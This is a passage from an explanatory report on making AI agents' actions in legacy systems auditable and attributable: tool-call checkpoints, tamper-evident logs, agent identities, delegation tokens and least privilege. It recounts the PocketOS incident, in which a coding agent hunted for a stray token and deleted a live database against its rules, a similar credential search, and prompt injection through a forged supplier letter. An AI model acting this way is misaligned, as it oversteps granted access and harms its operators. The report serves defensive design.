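2. The agent sends each request to the checkpoint, along with a reference to the task.
3. The checkpoint compares the request with the council's rules. It allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a member of staff.
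4. It writes the request and the decision to its own log.
5. If the answer is yes, it signs in to the finance system and makes the request.
6. It records the reply and passes it back to the agent.

The checkpoint can also look up and store the current value before each change, which supplies the old account number missing from the finance log. (Someone else could alter the record between the lookup and the change, but this should be rare.) The checkpoint's log would then cover all ten of the agent's actions in the earlier example, with all five fields for each change, and would include the approvals. The council would have no better record of what the four employees and two nightly jobs do, because their actions do not pass through the checkpoint.

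Organisations usually have to add their own check of an agent's tool calls against policy before the calls run. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the standard has no built-in point for this check. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a checkpoint for MCP that compares each call with a digitally signed authorisation, which lists the tools the agent may use, the permitted inputs, the period it covers and the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The checkpoint logs both approvals and refusals. *Mandato* describes the system and a plan for testing it but reports no results yet.

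*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports results for Aegis, an open-source checkpoint for agents' tool calls. A component in the agent software intercepts each call, pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the call's inputs, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input. It then applies the organisation's own rules. Calls that look risky go to a human reviewer, who sees the full request and has five minutes to allow or block it.

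Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks they had assembled, and it blocked all of them. It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

The delay is the most convincing of these results. Models often take one to thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice it. Even at 40 calls a minute, the council's agent would lose only a third of a second per minute. The false alarms could be more of a nuisance. At the same call rate, a 1.2% false alarm rate would interrupt roughly one call every two minutes. But all six false alarms had the same cause, a harmless "or" in a database query, and an administrator could write an exception for that.

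The perfect score against attacks deserves less weight. The test set was small, and Yuan and colleagues built it from documented techniques in the same categories that their patterns target. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack. More importantly for the council, a request to change a supplier's account number contains no malicious code, so it would probably match none of the 22 patterns. Aegis would then let it through unless the council had written a rule requiring approval. Aegis would record the request either way.

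*Auditable Agents* also cites these figures as evidence that thorough recording is practical. Yuan and Zhao are among its authors, so both papers rely on one set of tests by one group.

### Making later changes to the log detectable

An agent should not be able to alter its own record. The organisation also needs a tamper-evident log, in which later changes to an entry can be detected, so that administrators cannot alter the record unnoticed.

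The usual method relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to find other data that gives the same one. In a hash-chained log, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's own contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

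where H is the hash function. Suppose someone edits entry 3 to hide a bank change. The hash of entry 3 no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate it, the new hash no longer fits entry 4, and so on to the end of the log. The calculation costs almost nothing: *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another checkpoint, reports 0.73 microseconds for each record.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry in a hash chain and recalculate every hash from that point on. They can also delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Digital signatures address the first problem. Aegis signs each record with a secret key, and a forger without the key cannot produce valid signatures for altered entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection from none (level 0) through append-only logs (level 1) and hash chains (level 2) to signed records (level 3). Even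 level 3 depends on keeping the key away from anyone who might want to rewrite the log.

Signatures do not reveal whether entries are missing from the end of a log either, so it helps to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the organisation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* both propose publishing hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and *Mandato* uses certified timestamps. A council could achieve much the same by emailing the latest hash to its external auditor every evening. The hash would tell the auditor nothing about the log's contents, but if the council later rewrote that day's log, the log would no longer match the auditor's copy of the hash.

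None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the checkpoint records the wrong task reference, the chain will preserve the error. Nian and colleagues also point out that the protection isn't retroactive. If the council signed its finance log on day 45, the signature would not show whether anyone had edited the day 3 entry before then.

According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft format for agents' audit records that includes hash chains and makes signatures optional.

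### No other route

A checkpoint records all of the agent's requests only if the agent has no other way to reach the system. Tallam traces this requirement to complete mediation, one of Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic security principles, which requires a check on every access to every object.

Aegis does not meet the condition by itself. It intercepts calls inside the agent software, and Yuan and colleagues state that it offers no defence against calls made outside that software. If the agent can run a script that can find the finance system's password in a configuration file, the script's requests to that system will bypass Aegis.

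Where the credential is kept therefore matters a great deal. The council's agent has been using SVC_FIN, so moving it to a checkpoint with a new account is not enough. The old password still works, and a copy may remain in a file the agent can read. The council has to change that password, which means updating the two nightly jobs and telling the four employees. It should also set its firewall to block direct connections from the agent's machine to the finance server, which works even if the council has missed a copy of the password. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the reasoning behind such controls, which is that most changes an agent can make ultimately require an outgoing network request.

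Some routes are harder to spot. An agent that can save files in a shared folder may be able to change supplier records if a nightly job imports those files. A tool may also do more than its name suggests. *AgentBouncer* (2026) addresses this second problem for agents that write software. It intercepts the operating-system and network requests a running tool makes, and allows or denies each one based on the tool call that triggered it. A denied request fails as if the tool lacked permission, and the agent receives an explanation.

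The council can compare its poor finance log with the checkpoint's records to check for other routes into the finance system. If the log shows 212 changes in a week under the checkpoint's new account and the checkpoint recorded 209, then three changes either bypassed the checkpoint or went through it unrecorded. The comparison does not work for reads, which the finance system never logs, or for changes made under a different account.

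### What a checkpoint costs

Most of the cost is staff time, because someone has to define every request the agent may make, write the rules and keep both up to date. This is manageable for an invoice agent with a dozen operations, but much harder for a general assistant that works across many systems. The work also depends on how the old system accepts requests. If it accepts them only through screens designed for people, the checkpoint has to fill in those screens and may break when their layout changes.

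Staff also have to be available to decide on held requests. Under Aegis's five-minute limit, a change to bank details held at 02:14 would almost certainly expire before anyone saw it. The simplest solution for the council is to let the agent request such changes only during office hours.

A checkpoint can itself fail, and the council must then either stop the agent or let it continue unrecorded. Stopping is clearly better for invoices, where a delay of a few hours does little harm, but the choice would be harder for an agent that schedules ambulances. The checkpoint also holds a powerful credential and a copy of everything the agent has sent, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

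Storage is a small burden by comparison. If the agent ran constantly at 40 calls a minute, it would make 57,600 a day. At an assumed two kilobytes per entry, that is about 115 megabytes a day and 42 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The federal agency that told GAO it collected 7 terabytes of logs a day was recording its whole network, whereas a checkpoint records only one agent's requests.

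Privacy is a more serious limit on how much to keep. A complete record of an invoice agent's work contains suppliers' bank details and perhaps the names and addresses of sole traders, and data protection law generally expects organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, selective recording and storing hashes instead of content, but have not established which would leave enough detail for an audit. When the agent reads a supplier's file, the council could reasonably log which file it opened and when, without keeping a copy of the contents. When the agent changes bank details, the council needs to record the old and new account numbers in full, and should restrict who can see them.

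## Establishing which agent, person or program acted

A checkpoint lets the council identify its agent's requests from the day it starts running. It does not help with the change at 02:14 on day 3, which the finance log records only under SVC_FIN. The council wants to know who did it, and that question has three parts:

- Account: which login did the finance system accept?
- Actor: which agent, person or program was using that login?
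- Authority: who, if anyone, had told the actor to make the change?

Attributability is the degree to which an organisation can trace an action to the actor and to whoever authorised it. The council knows which account made the change, but the actor could be the agent, either of the two nightly jobs or any of four employees. The log does not record who authorised an action, so even proof that the agent made the change would not show who had set it to work.

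The log doesn't show which user acted, because all seven share one account and appear under the same name. The network addresses in the login records might have distinguished the agent from the staff, but the records for day 3 were gone by day 45.

If the agent had used a finance officer's login, the 02:14 entry would wrongly name the officer, who may have been asleep at the time. This is arguably worse for an investigation than an entry under SVC_FIN, because investigators can tell that SVC_FIN doesn't identify who acted, but could mistake the officer's name for proof. A dishonest officer could also blame the agent for their own actions, and nothing in the log could disprove the claim. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that people cannot credibly deny what they did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns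 that agents running commands with a user's authorisation undermine it.

### A separate identity for each agent

NIST advises giving every agent its own identifier, credential and permissions, and linking these to the person or system that operates it. Old software can usually support the first step, because almost any system with user accounts lets an administrator add more. The council could replace SVC_FIN with seven accounts, one for each user. It would have to reconfigure the nightly jobs and perhaps pay for extra licences, but not alter the finance system's code.

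This would have made a large difference on day 45, because the same sparse log entry would have pointed to one actor.

It is less obvious what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion of this question at the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco. Engineers have often blurred the difference between software and one running copy of it. If the council ran three copies of its invoice agent under one account at the end of the financial year, it would have a small version of the SVC_FIN problem. Sub-agents raise the same difficulty. A workable compromise is to give each agent one account in the old system and record the number of the running copy in the checkpoint's log. The checkpoint should also record which version of the model and instructions was in use, since an update can change an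 agent's behaviour without changing its account name.

### Credentials that expire quickly

A separate account identifies the agent only if nobody else can use its credential. NIST points out that a fixed key for a web service does not prove who is presenting it. An entry under the agent's account could therefore come from an employee or intruder who copied the key from a configuration file.

One remedy is to stop giving the agent a lasting secret. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open standard, issues identities to workloads, which are running programs. It typically works like this:

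1. The agent software starts and asks an identity service on its machine for a credential.
2. The service checks facts that it can observe for itself, such as which machine this is and which software package the program came from.
3. If these match what an administrator has registered, the service issues a signed credential containing the agent's identifier. It might last an hour.
4. The agent software presents the credential to other systems and fetches a new one before it expires.

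A thief who copies the credential on Monday cannot use it on Tuesday, which greatly reduces the number of people who could have produced a given log entry. The thief could still use it within the hour. To prevent this, NIST suggests Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires a program to show with each request that it holds a secret key matching its token. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September.

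These methods identify which software is running but not who or what is directing it, so they would not have exposed the attacker in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example.

### Tokens that contain both names

Separate accounts still leave out the person who gave the agent its task. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program use another on someone's behalf, has an extension that can supply this. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), define a way to trade one token for another. Suppose a finance officer asks the invoice agent at 09:30 to process the morning's invoices:

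1. The officer signs in, and the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, provides a token identifying the officer.
2. The agent software already has a token identifying the agent.
3. It sends both to the authorisation server and asks for a new token for the finance system. The officer's is the "subject token" and the agent's is the "actor token". The request can also specify limited permissions, such as reading invoices only.
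4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that council policy allows this agent to act for this officer.
5. It issues a token with the officer as the subject and the agent as the actor. Such tokens can be very short-lived, and the one in the standard's own example lasts one minute.
6. The finance system, if it can read the token, checks it and logs both names.

The actor field can also hold a delegation chain, which runs from the person who gave a task, through one or more agents and tools, to the system acted on. If the invoice agent delegates purchase-order matching to a sub-agent, a further exchange can produce a token with the officer as the subject, the sub-agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as the previous actor.

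An organisation can adopt token exchange without getting tokens that name both the user and the agent, because Jones and colleagues make the actor token optional and let the authorisation server decide whether to issue a token with both names. They distinguish delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity, from impersonation, in which the system receiving the token cannot tell the agent from the user. Impersonation therefore has the same problem as a borrowed login. The table shows what a good log could contain under each arrangement.

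| How the agent gets access | Actor in the log | Authority in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | One of several users | Missing |
| Employee's login | The employee, wrongly | The employee, rightly or not |
| Agent's own account | The agent | Missing |
| Impersonation token | The user, wrongly | The user |
| Delegation token | The agent | The user |

Even a delegation token is limited evidence of authority. It shows that the officer let the agent work in the finance system, but an officer who asks for the morning's invoices has not approved a new account number for a supplier. NIST mentions two ways to narrow this gap. Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe the permitted action in detail, and Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, carry the context of the original request through each later step. Overnight work raises another problem, because no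 officer is signed in at 02:14. An accurate record would then show that the agent acted under a standing instruction and name whoever approved it.

Research on authenticated delegation has similar limits. Nian and colleagues' *Auditable Agents* describes a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for signed delegation tokens that carry rules a program can check. These tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not the retries, hand-offs and approvals that follow. McGuinness also points out, in an individual draft standard called *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), that existing specifications provide the components but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to mark whether an actor is a person, an agent or a service. Two products could therefore both support delegation but be unable to process each other's tokens. That version of the draft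 expired on 1 November 2026.

### Where old systems discard the names

The council's finance system accepts a username and password and cannot read tokens. The checkpoint can read them, but it signs in to the finance system with its own account, so the finance system receives the checkpoint's account name instead of the officer's.

Many applications also lose users' names by connecting to their database through a single technical login. Some keep one session open and send many users' requests through it. A nightly job that imports a file signs in under its own account, and the file may not name whoever wrote each line. A system's age does not always explain the loss, since the Windows log entry from 2006 named both accounts involved. If an application has only one field for a user, someone has to choose which name to keep.

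The checkpoint should keep the other names by recording the officer, the agent and the running copy with each request. It can also give each request a number and write that number in the finance system's free-text reference field, if there is one. An investigator could then trace an altered supplier record to the checkpoint's entry, and from there to the officer, without matching times between two clocks. The checkpoint should take the officer's identity from the signed token, not from the agent, because the agent might supply the wrong name by mistake or because an attacker had misled it.

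*Auditable Agents* notes that checkpoints capture the program that made a call more reliably than the chain leading to it. The paper defines attribution completeness as the share of actions for which the record preserves the whole chain. The council's finance log scores 0 because it records no chain for any change. A checkpoint that stored the details above would score close to 1 for the agent's own work.

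An organisation that cannot keep all its logs should favour those from its identity and access systems. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) lists the fields an investigator would want about each access decision, including the identity, the action, the item and the verdict. Across five public datasets, identity-oriented logs could fill 64–75% of these fields, compared with 18–30% for network-oriented logs. These figures show only that the fields exist, not that anyone could join entries from different systems to reconstruct an incident.

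Keeping names can also reduce privacy. Flanagan warns that services that can link an agent's activities to one another and to its user may learn the user's goals and constraints as well as their actions. A supplier does not need to know which council officer's agent is querying an invoice. A service can confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it, so the council can send outside parties a reference that only the council can match to a person.

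### NIST's project on agent identity

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth and SPIFFE. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, would run the project and produce a practice guide for other organisations. The proposed scope covers agents used inside an organisation for office work, security and software development, but excludes agents from untrusted outsiders.

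NIST took comments from 5 February to 2 April and received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference programme entry. Spruce Systems (2026) asked for every working agent to have a unique identifier within its environment. Pindrop called "delegated AI accountability" the core challenge, meaning that actions agents take for people should remain attributable and verifiable. Both companies sell products in this area, but their diagnosis matches NIST's own.

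The August blog post, which drew on these comments, criticises heavy reliance on human approval as well as shared and long-lived credentials. People who receive constant requests start to click "allow" without reading, so a logged approval may show only that someone wanted to dismiss the prompt. Even a complete record is then weaker evidence that someone authorised the action. The council would do better to require approval only for bank changes than for every step the agent takes.

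A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback without a deadline, but had not yet produced the practice guide. An organisation deploying agents now can use the individual standards, but has no tested NIST design to copy. Most of those standards also require software that can read a modern token, so the guide may not help much with a system like the council's.

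### Estimating who made the 02:14 change

None of these remedies helps with actions taken before it was adopted. To work out which of SVC_FIN's seven users made the change on day 3, the council can only reason from what it knows about how they behave. The following inputs are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Actor | Share of all changes under SVC_FIN | Share of the actor's changes made between 02:00 and 03:00 | Share of the actor's changes that alter bank details |
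|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Two nightly jobs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Four employees | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3 |

The agent works round the clock, so about one twenty-fourth of its changes fall in any given hour. The jobs do half their work in this hour, and the staff almost never work at night.

It is easiest to imagine 100,000 changes under SVC_FIN. The agent would make 60,000 of them. Of these, 2,400 would fall between 02:00 and 03:00, and 480 of those would alter bank details. The same steps give 150 for the jobs and 3 for the staff, a total of 633. The probability that the agent made the change is therefore:

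P(agent) = (0.6 × 0.04 × 0.2) ÷ (0.0048 + 0.0015 + 0.00003) = 0.0048 ÷ 0.00633 ≈ 0.76

The probability is about 24% for the jobs and about 0.5% for the staff. These figures come from Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how common it is and how well it predicts the evidence.

The result depends heavily on the least certain inputs. If 4% rather than 1% of the jobs' changes altered bank details, the jobs would account for 600 of the imagined changes and the agent's probability would drop to 44%. The calculation also assumes that, for each actor, the hour of a change is unrelated to its type. That assumption is badly wrong if one of the jobs imports supplier updates at 02:00 every night.

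Fraud is a more serious problem, because the figures for staff describe their ordinary work, and an employee who wanted to redirect a supplier's payments might well choose the middle of the night. If staff made 10% of their bank changes in that hour instead of 0.1%, their share would rise from 0.5% to about 32%. The table also has no row for an outsider with a stolen password, which rules out that possibility. And it allows for only one actor, although the agent might have written a file that a nightly job then loaded.

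Whether 76% is enough depends on the decision. The council can stop payments to the new account and telephone the supplier without knowing who or what acted. It could reasonably suspend the agent for a few days on this evidence, because an unnecessary suspension does little harm. It should not discipline an employee, or demand compensation from the company that sold it the agent, because the conclusion would be wrong about one time in four even if every input were right. An English civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, which 76% appears to satisfy, but the other side would challenge the inputs, with some justification.

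The calculation is more useful for choosing what to check next, since one new piece of evidence helps more than refining the percentages. The jobs are the main rival explanation, and a programmer can read their code. If neither job can alter bank details, the agent's share rises to over 99% on these figures, though the same doubts about fraud and outsiders remain. If the agent's own trace covers that night and contains no such request, suspicion shifts to the jobs. Disks and backups may hold further evidence.

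### Tracing text to the agent that wrote it

Researchers have also tried to make output traceable to the agent that produced it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where several agents contribute to one document and the logs are missing. Its method, implicit execution tracing, hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's writing.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it chooses each from a range of likely candidates. The method gives every agent a secret key and uses the key to nudge these choices slightly, in a way that also depends on the preceding words. A reader sees normal text. An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate how well each token fits each agent's pattern. Single tokens are too noisy to be useful, so the auditor averages over a window of *w* tokens:

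score of agent *a* at position *t* = (1/*w*) × the sum of *a*'s token scores from position *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

The agent with the highest score is the likely author of that stretch. When the gap between the highest score and the next one shifts suddenly, the auditor marks a probable change of author.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. *Auditable Agents* also reports a different, harder test, in which the method had to identify the agent whose mistake caused a task to fail, using transcripts with all the agents' names removed. It was right only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, though this was clearly better than the 0% to 4.2% scored by other methods.

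The method could not have identified who changed the supplier's bank details. It needs a long enough stretch of text in which the model was free to choose among many words. An account number cannot carry a pattern, because changing even one digit would send the money elsewhere. The finance system also stores only the number, not the model's output. The nightly jobs and the employees have no keys, so the method could not have shown whether one of them made the change. Someone also has to build the method in before the text is generated, which requires control over the model's word probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models seldom give customers that control. The method is better suited to reports and emails that people have copied out of the system that produced them.

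### Grading an attribution

An investigator who writes "the agent did it" could mean anything from a guess to a proven fact. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that limits what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence. A "witness" here is a recording program that the agents cannot influence, and a "principal" is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

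| Tier | Evidence | What an investigator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the surviving records | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | Records from one witness, with proof that nobody altered them or left any out | What the records contain |
| E2 | As E1, plus replays showing that the harm would probably not have happened without the action | What caused the harm |
| E3 | As E2, confirmed by independent witnesses in different organisations | Which principal to name |

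The 76% estimate is at tier E0, and more careful arithmetic would not move it higher on this scale. Sardianos and colleagues argue that the recording an organisation sets up before an incident determines the highest tier it can reach. Without protected recording, everything stays at E0.

That seems too strict as a general rule. Employers and courts regularly reach sound conclusions from ordinary logs, witnesses and confessions, none of which would satisfy E1. The scale is also part of a design that nobody has yet built, and the design's largest acknowledged gap is working out when a replay is valid. A model's supplier may change the model without notice, in which case running the task again shows little about what happened the first time. But the scale's practice of stating the kind of evidence next to the conclusion is useful in everyday investigations. It is much safer to write "The agent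 probably made the change, judging by its usual hours" in a report than "The agent made the change".

A checkpoint with a signed log of numbered entries would bring the council near E1 for its agent. A gap in the numbers would show that an entry was missing. If the model's supplier kept its own copy of the request, the council would also have a record from a second organisation.

### From the actor to the person responsible

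Even if the council proved that the agent changed the bank details after reading a letter forged in the supplier's name, that would not settle who is responsible. The forger caused the change on purpose. An officer set the task, a manager let the agent alter bank details without approval, and a software company may have promised that the agent would detect forgeries. Responsibility depends on what each had a duty to do and could have prevented, which log entries don't record. Sardianos and colleagues therefore separate three findings: what caused the harm, how much each agent contributed to it, and which person or organisation is accountable, given what they could foresee and control.

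The contribution of each agent can itself be hard to measure when several are involved. The usual test asks whether the harm would have happened without a given agent. Suppose two identical invoice agents both receive the forged letter, and either would make the change if the other did not. Removing one of them prevents nothing, so each appears blameless. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect "attribution laundering", and propose a measure to expose it:

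ρ = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) ÷ effect of removing all the agents

An effect of 1 means that the removal would certainly have prevented the harm. For the two interchangeable agents, ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which means the two agents produced the harm together, but removing either one alone would not have prevented it. If one agent had read the letter and passed it to a second that made the change, removing either would have prevented the harm, and ρ = (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1. Organisations often run duplicate agents for reliability, so a high value is not a sign of bad intent. The measure is untested on real incidents, and Sardianos and colleagues cite a study which found that no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

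An organisation can partly settle accountability in advance, without any of this machinery, by giving each account a named owner who answers for whatever happens under it. An owner of SVC_FIN would have had good reason to ask why seven users shared one password. The council would also have known from the start whom to ask about the change on day 3, whichever of the seven had made it.

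## Limiting what an agent can do

The owner of an account can also decide what the account may do. SVC_FIN has seven users with different jobs, so its permissions have to cover everything any of them needs. The invoice agent therefore has access to parts of the finance system unrelated to invoices.

### Least privilege

The usual rule for limiting what an agent can do is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every user and program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error. They also help investigators, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission, so fewer need auditing. This second benefit gets less attention, but it matters a great deal where logs are poor.

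Several of the paper's other principles support this one. Complete mediation means checking every access, which a checkpoint relies on. It requires a reliable way to identify where each request came from, and a shared account does not provide one. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and adding what is needed. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks legitimate work and prompts a complaint, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause harm.

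Saltzer and Schroeder were less keen on compromise recording, which means accepting reliable evidence of misuse instead of preventing it. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the damage will be obvious. In computers, misuse rarely leaves physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the traces. Tamper-evident logs have since made this approach more practical, but an organisation with weak logs can't rely on it, so it depends more on prevention.

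NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards, makes least privilege a formal requirement in control AC-6, *Least Privilege*. The control covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as the users themselves, so it applies to AI agents without rewording. NIST also tells organisations to consider creating extra roles and accounts where they need them. Under a related requirement, *Non-privileged Access for Nonsecurity Functions*, people who hold powerful accounts must use ordinary ones for ordinary work.

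AC-6 leaves the details to each organisation. The council could apply it to the invoice agent as follows:

1. List what the agent must read and change to process an invoice.
2. Create a role in the finance system that allows only those actions, and an account with that role for the agent alone.
3. Leave out all security functions, such as creating users, editing roles and switching off logging.
4. Try the agent on ordinary invoices, and add a permission only when a legitimate task fails without it.
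5. Save a dated copy of the role's settings, and another whenever they change.

### Permissions as evidence

Suppose SVC_FIN can write to 12 tables in the finance database but needs only two of them, invoices and suppliers, to process invoices. One night the agent malfunctions, and the council then loses that night's change log. An investigator has to suspect all 12 tables. If the council had given the agent a role that could write only to those two, the investigator could rule out the agent as the cause of any error in the other ten.

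Where a system does not record actions, an agent's permissions are the only firm limit on what it could have done. A missing log entry proves little when the log is incomplete. Comparing database tables with a backup may reveal changes, but only if a suitable backup exists, and it can't show what the agent read.

The council's finance system never logs reads, so the council cannot tell which tables the agent has read. Suppose SVC_FIN, the account the agent uses, can read 30 tables, including payroll, but the agent needs only five, none of which holds payroll data. If an attacker took control of the agent, the council could not rule out that someone had copied the payroll, and might have to warn every employee. If the agent's role were limited to those five tables, the council could rule this out at once.

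Narrow permissions would also have reduced the number of possible sources for the change on day 3, even if the log had missed it. If the seven users had had separate accounts, and only the agent and one finance officer could edit suppliers, the council would have had two possible sources to check and could have ruled out the nightly jobs.

The bound has limits of its own. It has to be in place beforehand, since a role narrowed on day 45 proves nothing about day 3. The council also needs to know what the permissions were on the night in question, which is the reason for keeping dated copies. An agent that can edit its own role has no firm bound at all. And the agent's own account is only part of the calculation:

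what the agent could have done = what its own credential allows + what any other credential within its reach allows + what other programs will do at its request

### The PocketOS deletion

The credentials an agent can find can matter far more than the ones it was given. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't work, the agent looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. The token was for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups, with a single request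 that took nine seconds.

The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything. But the incident shows that a written rule is not a permission limit, since the model may fail to follow it. A token without permission to delete would have blocked the request regardless.

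Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that the token could do anything else. According to Crane, customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning that it gave full control. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens did exist, for a single workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's had account-wide access, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which to pick. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, called Crane's token a "fully permission API token", according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

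Both sides therefore agree that the token could do much more than manage domains. It is less clear whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, but they apparently restrict only where the holder can act, not which operations it can perform there. A token for managing a live service's domains might still have been able to delete that service's data. Railway also offered finer permissions, but designed them for outside apps that act for a user.

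PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data, which Cooper and Crane both say took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route the agent used had no delay. Railway has since added one to that route.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log. An agent hit a sign-in error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Before relying on an agent's permissions, an organisation should search the agent's machine for stray credentials and remove them.

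### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse permissions that it rightly holds when someone else supplies the instructions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that prepares code to run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

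Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, which it could not keep apart. An invoice agent is in much the same position when it reads a letter that gives a supplier's new account number. The council has authorised the agent to edit supplier records, but whoever wrote the letter chose the number. An agent is also easier to misdirect than a compiler. The compiler's user could choose only a file name, but an attacker can change what an agent does next by planting text in a document, a technique called prompt injection.

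The risk varies widely between models and attacks. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each combination. Agents that decided one step at a time followed attackers' instructions to misuse their permissions 91% of the time on average, and agents that planned first did so 79% of the time. Newer models did much better in a July 2026 test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned that test from an outside company and has an interest in how its models compare. The attacks also differed from those in the earlier study, so an organisation can't assume its own agent would do as well.

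Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for that file.

Other programs can be deputies as well, such as a nightly job that imports files the agent has saved.

### Why agents' permissions are hard to narrow

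To apply least privilege, someone has to know what access the job requires. A general office assistant might need almost anything, so the person setting it up has to choose between frequent failures and broad access.

Letting a model choose the permissions does not solve this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes tests in which leading models withheld permissions that a task needed and granted others that it didn't. Telling such a model to be more cautious would make it withhold even more. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites similar results to argue that permission can't be reduced to a single scale from strict to generous.

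A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. The invoice agent could check a supplier's address by reading the supplier table or by running a monthly report that lists addresses and total payments. Each route exposes something the other doesn't, so neither is plainly narrower. People often settle such questions with ranked permission levels, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that the rankings can hide large differences. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses where software accepts requests) and one that reaches 11.

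Old systems make the problem worse, because many offer only a few broad roles, such as "clerk" and "manager". If the council's clerk role covers all 12 tables, the finance system cannot limit the agent to two, so a checkpoint has to do it.

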